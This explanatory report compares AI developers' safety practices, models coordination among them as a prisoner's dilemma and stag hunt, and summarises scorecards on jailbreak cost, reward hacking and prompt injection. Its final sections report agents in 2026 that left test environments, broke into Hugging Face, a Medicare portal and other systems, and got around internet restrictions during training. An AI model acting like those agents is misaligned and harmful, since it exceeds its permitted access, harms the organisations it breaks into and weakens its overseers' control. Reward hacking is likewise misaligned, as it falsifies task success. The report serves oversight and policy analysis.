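# How AI developers differ in safety, cooperation and restraint, and why this makes coordination harder

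## In what ways can AI developers differ on safety, and what would they need to coordinate on?

Companies, nonprofits, universities and governments all build advanced AI models, and they handle the dangers differently. The most capable models come from frontier developers, organisations whose models are the best in the world or at most a few months behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. No single law or treaty binds all of them, so how a developer responds when a model looks dangerous depends mostly on its own rules, its owners, its home government and its rivals. A safety standard for everyone would require agreement among parties who see the danger differently.

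In 2026 two companies handled nearly the same capability in opposite ways. In the spring Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyber exploits by itself, both finding a flaw in software and writing the code to attack it. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model. It published the trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter the model, and nobody can undo the release. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic tested both models on flaws in the engine of Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3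 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Anthropic sells a rival product, so its test results deserve somewhat less weight. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts it level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. So the two models are close, though probably not equal in every area.

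Zhipu's decision to release open weights was not obviously wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute, as reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, calls open weights "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", but it also says they let users keep their data in-house, pay less and build on a model that no provider can switch off.

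### Three traits, and how they come apart

Safety responsiveness is how readily a developer changes what it does when evidence of risk appears, including when the change hurts its own interests. For example, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, over hacking abilities found in safety testing. Cooperativeness is how far a developer shares information, lets outsiders check its claims, and makes and keeps joint commitments. The remaining trait is the ability to constrain deployment by limiting who may use a model, for what, or when. These limits can apply to the developer's own staff and automated agents as well as to customers.

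A developer can have one of these traits and lack another. The French company Mistral could have kept its largest model restricted but did not want to. For about three weeks in October 2026, people could reach Mistral Large 4 only through the company's own interface. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral published the weights on schedule on 29 October, while conceding that the model could make real attacks easier. In CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*, Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, explained that he was "not comfortable living in a world in which open weights do not exist", and granted that after release "it's impossible to contain access".

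That is a considered position, and Mistral took precautions. By its own account it adjusted the safeguards before release, and it gives a specialised variant only to selected partners. Still, once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can do very little about dangers it finds later. If Mistral had found a worse danger in November, it could have warned people and withheld the next model, but the copies already released would have kept running.

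OpenAI had the opposite problem that summer. It was willing to hold Astra back, but it was slow to notice behavior it needed to restrict. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* notes that the company had recently taken days to discover that its own agents had left a test environment and got into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models.

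Judging cases like these takes three kinds of evidence: stated intentions, observed conduct and capacity. Stated intentions are the easiest to produce, and most of them appear in safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers say which capabilities will trigger which safeguards. Some frameworks have included a pause pledge, a commitment to stop training or release if the safeguards are inadequate. Observed conduct is better evidence, especially when the developer gave up money or time. Capacity means the security, monitoring and control over copies of a model needed to make a restriction work, and outsiders often learn about these only when they fail.

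The August episode involved all three. OpenAI's framework rates cyber capability on a scale that includes the levels High and Critical. According to The Next Web, Astra stalled because OpenAI could not rule out Critical, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised hacking model, went out to vetted defenders because OpenAI rated it only High. The framework determined which models OpenAI could release, but OpenAI decided separately who could use them and enforced that decision through identity checks, monitoring and approved-use rules. Someone who read only the framework would not have learned about these access limits or whether the monitoring worked.

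### Who the actors are

A listed company, such as Google's parent Alphabet, answers to public shareholders. In a founder-controlled company, one person holds the deciding vote, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta even though its shares trade publicly. A public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with returns. A nonprofit has no shareholders and is funded by donations, grants or, like the OpenAI Foundation, a stake in a company. Universities and state laboratories also build models, usually well behind the frontier. heise online's *Mistral 3* mentions Apertus, a Swiss language model that researchers at ETH Zurich helped to develop.

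Governments fund AI developers, buy from them and regulate them. The EU, for instance, has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It relaxes these duties for freely licensed models unless it classes the models as a systemic risk.

These categories overlap and only partly explain how developers behave. Anthropic and Mistral both have investors who expect a return, but Anthropic restricted access to its strongest hacking model, while Mistral published its own.

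### What there is to agree on

Coordination means that developers or governments adopt a common restriction that would disadvantage any one of them that adopted it alone. Possible restrictions range from fairly easy to very hard to coordinate on.

Sharing incident reports is probably the easiest thing to coordinate on, because a report gives away little of commercial value. But the first developer to report its failures looks worse than those that keep quiet. The nuclear industry overcame this problem after the accident at Three Mile Island. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes how the operators created and funded a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry.

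Common tests require more of a developer, because it has to accept someone else's measure of its product. The UK institute has shown that one body can run the same tests on open-weight and closed models. It used 70 narrow cyber tasks and, separately, simulated network attacks. One of these was a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to five months on the narrow tasks and by about seven months on the simulated networks. The institute is less confident in the second figure because it is based on fewer scenarios. Even with a common test, then, a developer that dislikes its score will find something to dispute.

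Common release conditions go further by requiring every developer to accept the same threshold and the same consequence for crossing it. A finding like OpenAI's on Astra would then delay a rival's model too. At this level, restrictions start to cost developers real revenue, and they may rule out the business model of a company that publishes its models' weights.

A common pace of development is the hardest thing to agree on. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. CeSIA's *Key issues* quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, on the main options: the larger developers might pause further training, pause deployment, or avoid kinds of training that look riskier. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that developers cooperate by taking precautions and need not stop competing. That holds for incident reports, tests and release conditions,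 but it is much harder to apply to pace, because frontier developers compete on speed and a rival's training run is largely invisible from outside.

### The game between two developers

Each of these agreements faces a collective action problem, because all developers would do better if everyone complied, but each has a reason not to. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, describes this problem for AI. In the paper, a developer cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, and defects if it lets that level drop to move faster. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Higher numbers are better, and developer A's payoff is listed first.

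| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, and B reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

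Let *a* stand for A's payoff when both cooperate, *b* for its payoff when it cooperates alone, *c* for its payoff when it defects alone, and *d* for its payoff when both defect. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will cooperate. Askell and colleagues take it to be rational for A to cooperate when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

With the numbers in the table, this condition becomes 3*p* > 4*p* + 1, which no probability satisfies. A would therefore defect even if it were certain that B would cooperate.

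Now suppose that a regulator fines defectors, or customers leave them, so that defecting alone brings 2 instead of 5. If B cooperates, A now prefers to cooperate too, because it gets 3 rather than 2. If B defects, A still prefers to defect. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The condition becomes 3*p* > *p* + 1, so A cooperates once it thinks B is more likely than not to cooperate, whereas under the original payoffs no assurance about B would have been enough.

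Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a term in the inequality.

Transparency can raise trust, which is *p* here, and so can a public commitment, although a commitment demands little of a developer until it has to be honored. OpenAI promised in 2018 that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Trust helps in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma above it doesn't help and slightly increases the temptation to defect, because A gains 1 point by defecting when it expects B to defect and 2 points when it expects B to cooperate. Building trust among developers who still gain from defecting may therefore achieve less than its advocates hope.

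Shared upside is *a*. Airlines, in OpenAI's example, all gain commercially from strict safety regulation.

The shared downside is *d*, the payoff each developer gets if they all defect. A lower *d* encourages cooperation. For example, mutual defection is less appealing if one developer's disaster would reduce public trust in all of them. US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after such an accident, at Three Mile Island.

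Exposure is the loss a developer suffers when it cooperates alone, so low exposure means a higher *b*. When the EU banned lead solder from electronics sold there, a manufacturer that complied lost little to firms that did not, because those firms could not sell in the EU. Developers that restrict cyber models are more exposed. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a programme that limits advanced cyber tools to approved defenders. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some security researchers complain that the limits leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. One developer's restraint achieves less when another developer has published a similar model.

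Advantage, written *c*, is what a developer gains by defecting while the others cooperate. It is small for a maker of USB connectors, because a non-standard plug would not fit other companies' devices. It may be large for an AI developer a few weeks behind the leader, which is why Askell and colleagues expect close competition among the leading developers to make the problem worse.

Some terms affect the threshold more than others. In the stag hunt, A needs *p* above one half. Adding one point to *a*, or subtracting one from *c*, lowers the threshold to one third. Adding half a point to *b*, or subtracting half a point from *d*, does the same. With these numbers, protecting the developer that complies is twice as effective per point as punishing the one that cheats. Other numbers would give other ratios, but penalties are still only one of the tools available.

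Developers also deal with each other more than once, which makes cooperation easier. If a single betrayal ends cooperation for good, A's choice in the original table is between 3 in every round and 5 now followed by 1 in every later round. A does better on average by cooperating if the chance of a further round is always above one half. Askell and colleagues accept that repeated games are generally easier to solve, but warn that very rapid progress could remove this advantage. A developer that expects one breakthrough to settle the contest faces something close to a single-round game.

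This analysis may not describe the real industry well. The model assumes a reward for being first, but Askell and colleagues admit that late entrants often do better because they can copy the leader's research, and they present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also note that drug companies race but have not dropped their safety standards, which they attribute to minimums set by regulation, liability and customers. In a newer model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, competing firms are again tempted to put speed first. In practice, developers can also cooperate to different degrees, and one may defect unintentionally by misjudging a risk.

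A more serious limitation of the table is that it gives both developers the same payoffs. Suppose that A faces the stag hunt, with 2 for defecting alone, while B would still get 5 for doing so, because B thinks the danger is remote or has no regulator who would punish it. B defects whatever A does. A can see this, so it sets *p* at zero and defects too, although it would have cooperated with a developer like itself. Both get 1.

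Differences in capacity also make coordination harder, even when developers have good intentions. B's restriction will hold only if B is both willing and able to maintain it. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is willing and, if it is willing, a 60% chance that it can keep its model and agents under control. Then *p*, the probability that B's restriction will hold, is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. Cooperation in the stag hunt required *p* to be above 0.5, so A would defect even though it thinks B is probably sincere. A would have the same two doubts about each additional developer at the frontier.

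## What do independent comparisons of developers' safety practices show?

Several outside groups compare developers on safety, which gives rivals more evidence than the developers' own statements do. Some grade the companies on policies, disclosures and past conduct, while others attack the models and count the failures.

### Grading the companies

One of the broadest comparisons is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies since November 2024. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and uses evidence gathered up to 3 June. It groups 37 indicators, such as whether a company protects whistleblowers or lets outsiders test a model before release, into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation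 for extreme risks from systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

Most of the evidence was public. The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey about practices they seldom disclose. Seven outside experts, six of them academics, then gave letter grades. Each expert graded only the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. An A is worth 4.0 points and a C 2.0, and an overall score below 0.7 is an F.

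The winter grades in the table come from the Los Angeles Times' *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* (2025).

| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | yes |
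| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | no |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | no |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | no |
| Mistral | not included | F | 0.33 | no |

The institute's report lists OpenAI's grade as a C+ in the text but a C in the table. The C fits the grading scale, since OpenAI's score is below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

Anthropic came first overall and in five of the six domains. OpenAI narrowly led the sixth, risk assessment, where reviewers credited it with a broader set of tests and more outside testing. The failing grades went to DeepSeek in China, Mistral in Europe, and xAI, Elon Musk's US company, which makes the Grok models.

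Some of the underlying facts need no expert judgment. Five of the nine companies had published a safety framework, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had not. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. None had tested the flagship model under review in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of their safety tests.

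Existential safety was the weakest domain. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a D+, and six companies failed. So the leaders are ahead of the others but not close to what the reviewers consider adequate. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pause pledges.

Meta's grade rose and four grades fell between the two editions, but this may not mean the industry got worse, because the institute also changed its measure. It added an indicator on serious incidents and another on military use, and the panel went from eight reviewers to seven, with one new member. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, so reviewers had less information about it. Its fall from D to F may reflect that lack of information as much as the company's practices. The grades use evidence up to 3 June, so they don't account for OpenAI's delay of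 Astra, Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 or Mistral's release of Large 4.

### The cost of breaking a model's safeguards

Testing the models directly depends much less on what companies choose to publish. In the week of 13 July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested four models for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to help with a request it should refuse. The models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, count a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The fields were chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks on each model, 1,000 assembled at random and 500 by an expert.

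The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's attacks included 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither set included any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI used the random results to estimate the average amount that an attacker with its tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak. The amount was about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For Claude and GPT, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports only that it would be more than $14,000, if such a jailbreak exists at all. Grok was cheapest to break in the cyber field, at $24.

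The older models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks in the test, which makes it less likely that Anthropic and OpenAI were simply lucky with one release. xAI improved in biology, where the expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, so it can evidently close such a gap. Its results in the other four fields stayed about as bad or got worse.

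Timm and colleagues attribute the stronger safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Earlier testing at the UK's AI Security Institute supports this explanation. Davies (2025) found in *State of Jailbreaks* that a model's general capability predicted less than a tenth of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks. Some models that could be jailbroken within 10 minutes took 7 hours to jailbreak six months later. Resistance depends mainly on how much engineering work a developer puts into it, so it is fair to treat a large gap between models of similar capability as evidence about their developers.

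Davies also found that every frontier system could be broken with enough effort. FAR.AI's zeros are compatible with that, because its test left out attacks that adapt to the model under attack. They show only that two models resisted common methods. The test has other weaknesses. One person assembled the expert attacks, and the automatic grader missed a third of the successful jailbreaks in biology. FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were accurate enough to help anyone do harm, and its prices apply only to someone with its tools. Timm and colleagues argue that none of this changes the comparison between models. Their argument is persuasive for the gap between the two pairs of models, because one pair had hundreds of failures and the other had none, but the test cannot rank Claude against GPT.

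### Cheating on tasks and obeying hidden instructions

An AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, can go wrong even when its user isn't trying to jailbreak it. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 tests. TechCrunch reported the first results, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives most of the figures.

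One evaluation measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. For example, a coding agent might alter the test its program has to pass. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and the seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 was at 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at 62.8%.

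Another test measures how well models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while working. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best. Gray Swan compromised them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

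Google therefore has models at both ends of Gray Swan's results, and its place changes again in the other comparisons.

| Developer | Safety Index score | Cost of a universal jailbreak | Reward hacking | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | over $14,000 (Fable 5) | 4.1% (Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5) | close behind Google |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | over $14,000 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | no figure reported |
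| Google | 2.01 | $278 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 2.3% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| xAI | 0.65 | $58 (Grok 4.5) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | no figure reported |

Someone choosing a model to read untrusted email would pick Google's Argon, but a person who had seen only the reward hacking test would avoid Google altogether. Both conclusions rest on good evidence about particular models, but that evidence isn't enough to judge the company as a whole.

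Part of the contrast may come from the models, though, because Flash is Google's cheaper and faster line while Argon is a frontier model. Cleaner evidence that the measure matters comes from *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the network company Cisco that tested the same closed models with single harmful requests and then with attacks spread over a longer conversation. The two methods ranked the models differently. GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test, but in July it scored 78.47 in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), a security ranking from another technology vendor. An Nvidia model scored 83.68, an Alibaba model scored 81.13, and Anthropic's best models scored above 93.

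F5's score for GPT-5.5 had also risen by 13 points since the previous edition. The increase could be due to new safeguards around the model or a change in the testing, but either way, a score can go out of date within weeks.

Small differences in Gray Swan's results deserve little weight. If the 25 reward hacking scenarios count equally, a model that cheated every time in one of them and never in the others would score 4%. GPT-6.2 Astra differs from the two Claude models by less than that. The wording of prompts also matters. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a smaller evaluation of OpenAI and Anthropic models in four scenarios, found that the results were highly sensitive to changes in the prompt. Rates above 50% are harder to dismiss because they require cheating in a large share of the scenarios.

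Gray Swan has ties to the companies that it tests. It built 12 of its new tests with Nvidia, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes co-wrote the report on its earlier prompt injection competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The results give this some support, since Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection and Google, which had no staff among the report's co-writers, came first. In that earlier competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least some of the time (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). A rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks would still be a concern for a company whose agent reads thousands of hostile messages.

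### Objections to the scorecards

The Safety Index is the most exposed to criticism, because it depends on a small panel and on the companies' own disclosures.

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, but the effect of one reviewer can be estimated. If three reviewers grade each domain and one of them raises a company's grade in one domain by a full letter, its domain score rises by a third of a point and its overall score by about 0.06. That is enough to put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, or to give OpenAI a C+. Google DeepMind would need five such increases to match OpenAI, and Meta would need them in 13 of its 18 grades to match Google DeepMind.

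Averaging the reviewers' scores does not remove a bias they share. All seven worked from evidence that the institute had prepared, and at least one runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and another records its position on safety laws. A company that thinks such measures are mistaken could lose marks for that opinion. These are only two of the 37 indicators, so they cannot explain the large gaps, but they mean that the index partly measures agreement with its makers.

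Other scorecards rely less on a panel's judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It uses the same four headings as the institute does for that domain: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The institute took its version from the nonprofit SaferAI. Because the scorecards have so much in common, agreement between them would be weaker confirmation than it might appear.

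Companies' limited disclosure is a larger problem than the panel. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are true. Companies also rarely disclose how well they protect their models' weights from theft, so the institute cannot assess this. A careful company that publishes nothing can receive the same F as a careless one. The reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the absence of reported whistleblowing incidents at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some took it as mildly favourable and others thought there was nothing to assess.

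The survey adds to the difficulty. The five companies that answered it all ranked above the four that did not. Answering clearly helped in some domains, because reviewers learned about whistleblowing arrangements at Meta and Google DeepMind partly through the survey. But careful companies may also be more willing to answer. Answering does not seem to earn a good grade by itself, since Z.ai answered and finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

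One objection to Mistral's last place is that the index does not suit open-weight developers. Several indicators do assume that the developer runs the model on its own servers. They cover watermarks on the model's output, disclosure of its standing instructions, and protection against fine-tuning (further training that can remove safeguards). Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can get around all of these. No indicator is specifically for the benefit of open weights to outside researchers, although reviewers could give some credit for it under support for external research.

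This objection is fair, but Mistral's grade would be low even without the problem it identifies. Watermarking and protection against fine-tuning fall under current harms, where Mistral got an F and Anthropic a B-. If the reviewers had given Mistral a B- there too, its overall score would have risen by less than half a point, still behind Alibaba Cloud and far behind Meta. A company that publishes weights can still write a safety framework, test for dangerous capabilities before release and protect whistleblowers, and Mistral did badly on all of these. Z.ai also publishes weights and scored more than twice as high, although the institute attributes much of its rating to Chinese regulation.

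Developers with good safety documents can also get poor results in practice. Google DeepMind received a C+ for risk assessment, the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI, about six weeks before FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for one of Google DeepMind's flagship models at a cost of $278 each. xAI had a published framework and got a better grade for it than Z.ai, which had none, but one reviewer judged that xAI's thresholds were not binding because no one at the company had defined authority to act on them.

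Even so, reading developers' documents closely can reveal weaknesses. The reviewers noted that outside testing of OpenAI's models had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, and the institute urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before it begins. That same summer, OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had left a test environment.

### The differences that hold up

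The best-supported gap is between xAI and both Anthropic and OpenAI. It appears in the index, in FAR.AI's tests and in Gray Swan's reward hacking results. Three organisations produced these with different methods, and the tests covered more than one generation of models. Shared bias among the institute's reviewers cannot explain jailbreaks that FAR.AI found by random search. A rival has good reason to think xAI less likely than Anthropic or OpenAI to spend money on safeguards without outside pressure.

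There is no comparable basis for ranking Anthropic against OpenAI. Anthropic leads the index by 0.38 points, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either, and OpenAI's lead on reward hacking is small enough that a single scenario could account for it. Google's record is too mixed for a single position. It has more safety policy and testing than most of the industry, and its newest models have excellent defences against prompt injection, but it has serious failures elsewhere.

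Open-weight models do worse on average in most of these tests. Davies found them about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst on reward hacking, and open models were generally more vulnerable to prompt injection. But the two models with the highest reward hacking rates, Grok and Gemini Flash, were closed. Keeping the weights private makes safeguards possible, but doesn't guarantee that a company will build them.

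Evidence is thinnest for the developers at the bottom of the index. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes a Chinese effort to fill some of this gap, in which Concordia AI tracks models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Such tests can show what a model does, but not how DeepSeek or Mistral makes decisions, who inside the company could stop a release, or whether its security would hold. Either company may be more careful than its F suggests, but a rival asked to accept a burdensome restriction alongside it would have little evidence to justify trusting it.

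## What did developers do when their own models gave cause for alarm?

Scorecards give little idea of what a developer will do when its own model causes trouble and stopping costs money. Some evidence emerged in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each admitted that models they were testing had broken into real computer systems.

Most of these incidents began as evaluations of hacking ability. In these evaluations, the developer gives a model practice targets in an environment that should have no route to the outside world, often with the usual safeguards reduced to show the model's full ability. In these cases the isolation failed, or someone had set it up wrongly, and the agents went after real targets.

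| Incident (2026) | Who made it public | Who investigated | What the developer stopped or changed | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face on 16 July, without knowing the source; OpenAI on 21 July | OpenAI with CrowdStrike; METR and Redwood Research separately | Two-week pause in some training; largest planned run on hold for longer | Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers |
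| OpenAI: Medicare portal, 18 June | Australia's prime minister, on 24 September | OpenAI; an Australian task force and a parliamentary inquiry | Immediate notice to affected parties from now on | Log review at over US$500,000 a day |
| OpenAI: training run, 20 September | OpenAI, within about a week | OpenAI | 11-day pause for its most capable models; that model's training abandoned | No figure |
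| Anthropic: three organisations, from April | Anthropic, on 30 July | Anthropic, which later commissioned an outside review | Outside hacking evaluations; higher-risk training for several weeks | No figure |
| Meta: pre-release testing | Meta, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### The warnings before Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the attack without knowing who was responsible, then published a security notice on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff linked its models to the intrusion on 20 July, and the company came forward the next day. That was quick, but OpenAI had missed earlier chances to make the link.

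According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff let the evaluation continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, which the security team repaired. Those leading the response did not understand the significance of what colleagues had seen in May, so the team restarted the evaluations, and within days the agents had breached Hugging Face.

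OpenAI already had automated monitors that might have caught them. It used these to read models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it knew about this incident.

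OpenAI's response was substantial. The security firm CrowdStrike advised on its investigation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behavior independently and published their own report on 26 August. OpenAI isolated the weights of the research model mainly responsible. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The company also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run. A later OpenAI post, *Path to Astra*, gives 28 August as the restart date.

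OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research but gives few figures. The most concrete is for the new monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. A developer that skips this step can use that computing power for research.

The August pause is good evidence that OpenAI will make a sacrifice, but weaker evidence of why it does so. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the break-in and the possibility that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking in OpenAI's framework. The pause also followed a month of bad publicity. It came before the Alabama attorney general's subpoena of late August, so the subpoena cannot explain it.

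### Telling the victims

OpenAI handled the Australian breach much worse. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), an unreleased model obtained non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing old training records, and emailed the government at a publicly listed address on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two weeks later.

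Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* puts the delay at 84 days, which is correct if the count starts with the intrusion. For most of that time, OpenAI did not know about the intrusion because its detection was poor. It then chose to withhold the information for 10 to 40 days, depending on when in August it found out.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. OpenAI says the model reached no personal health records.

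OpenAI delayed at least one other disclosure. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that the company did not disclose the hijacking while it dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had no settled rule for such cases until 16 September. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports that the company then described six instances of unexpected behavior and promised to investigate and report misalignment, meaning actions by a model that go against what people intended.

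OpenAI seems to have acted differently after that. It told the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. Kwon told the inquiry that the company would now notify affected parties before it fully understood what had happened, and that it was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the review was costing more than US$500,000 a day and using about 7,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

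### The September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI research model got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the failure left staff confused about whether to stop the run, and they ended it manually about two and a half hours after acknowledging the alert.

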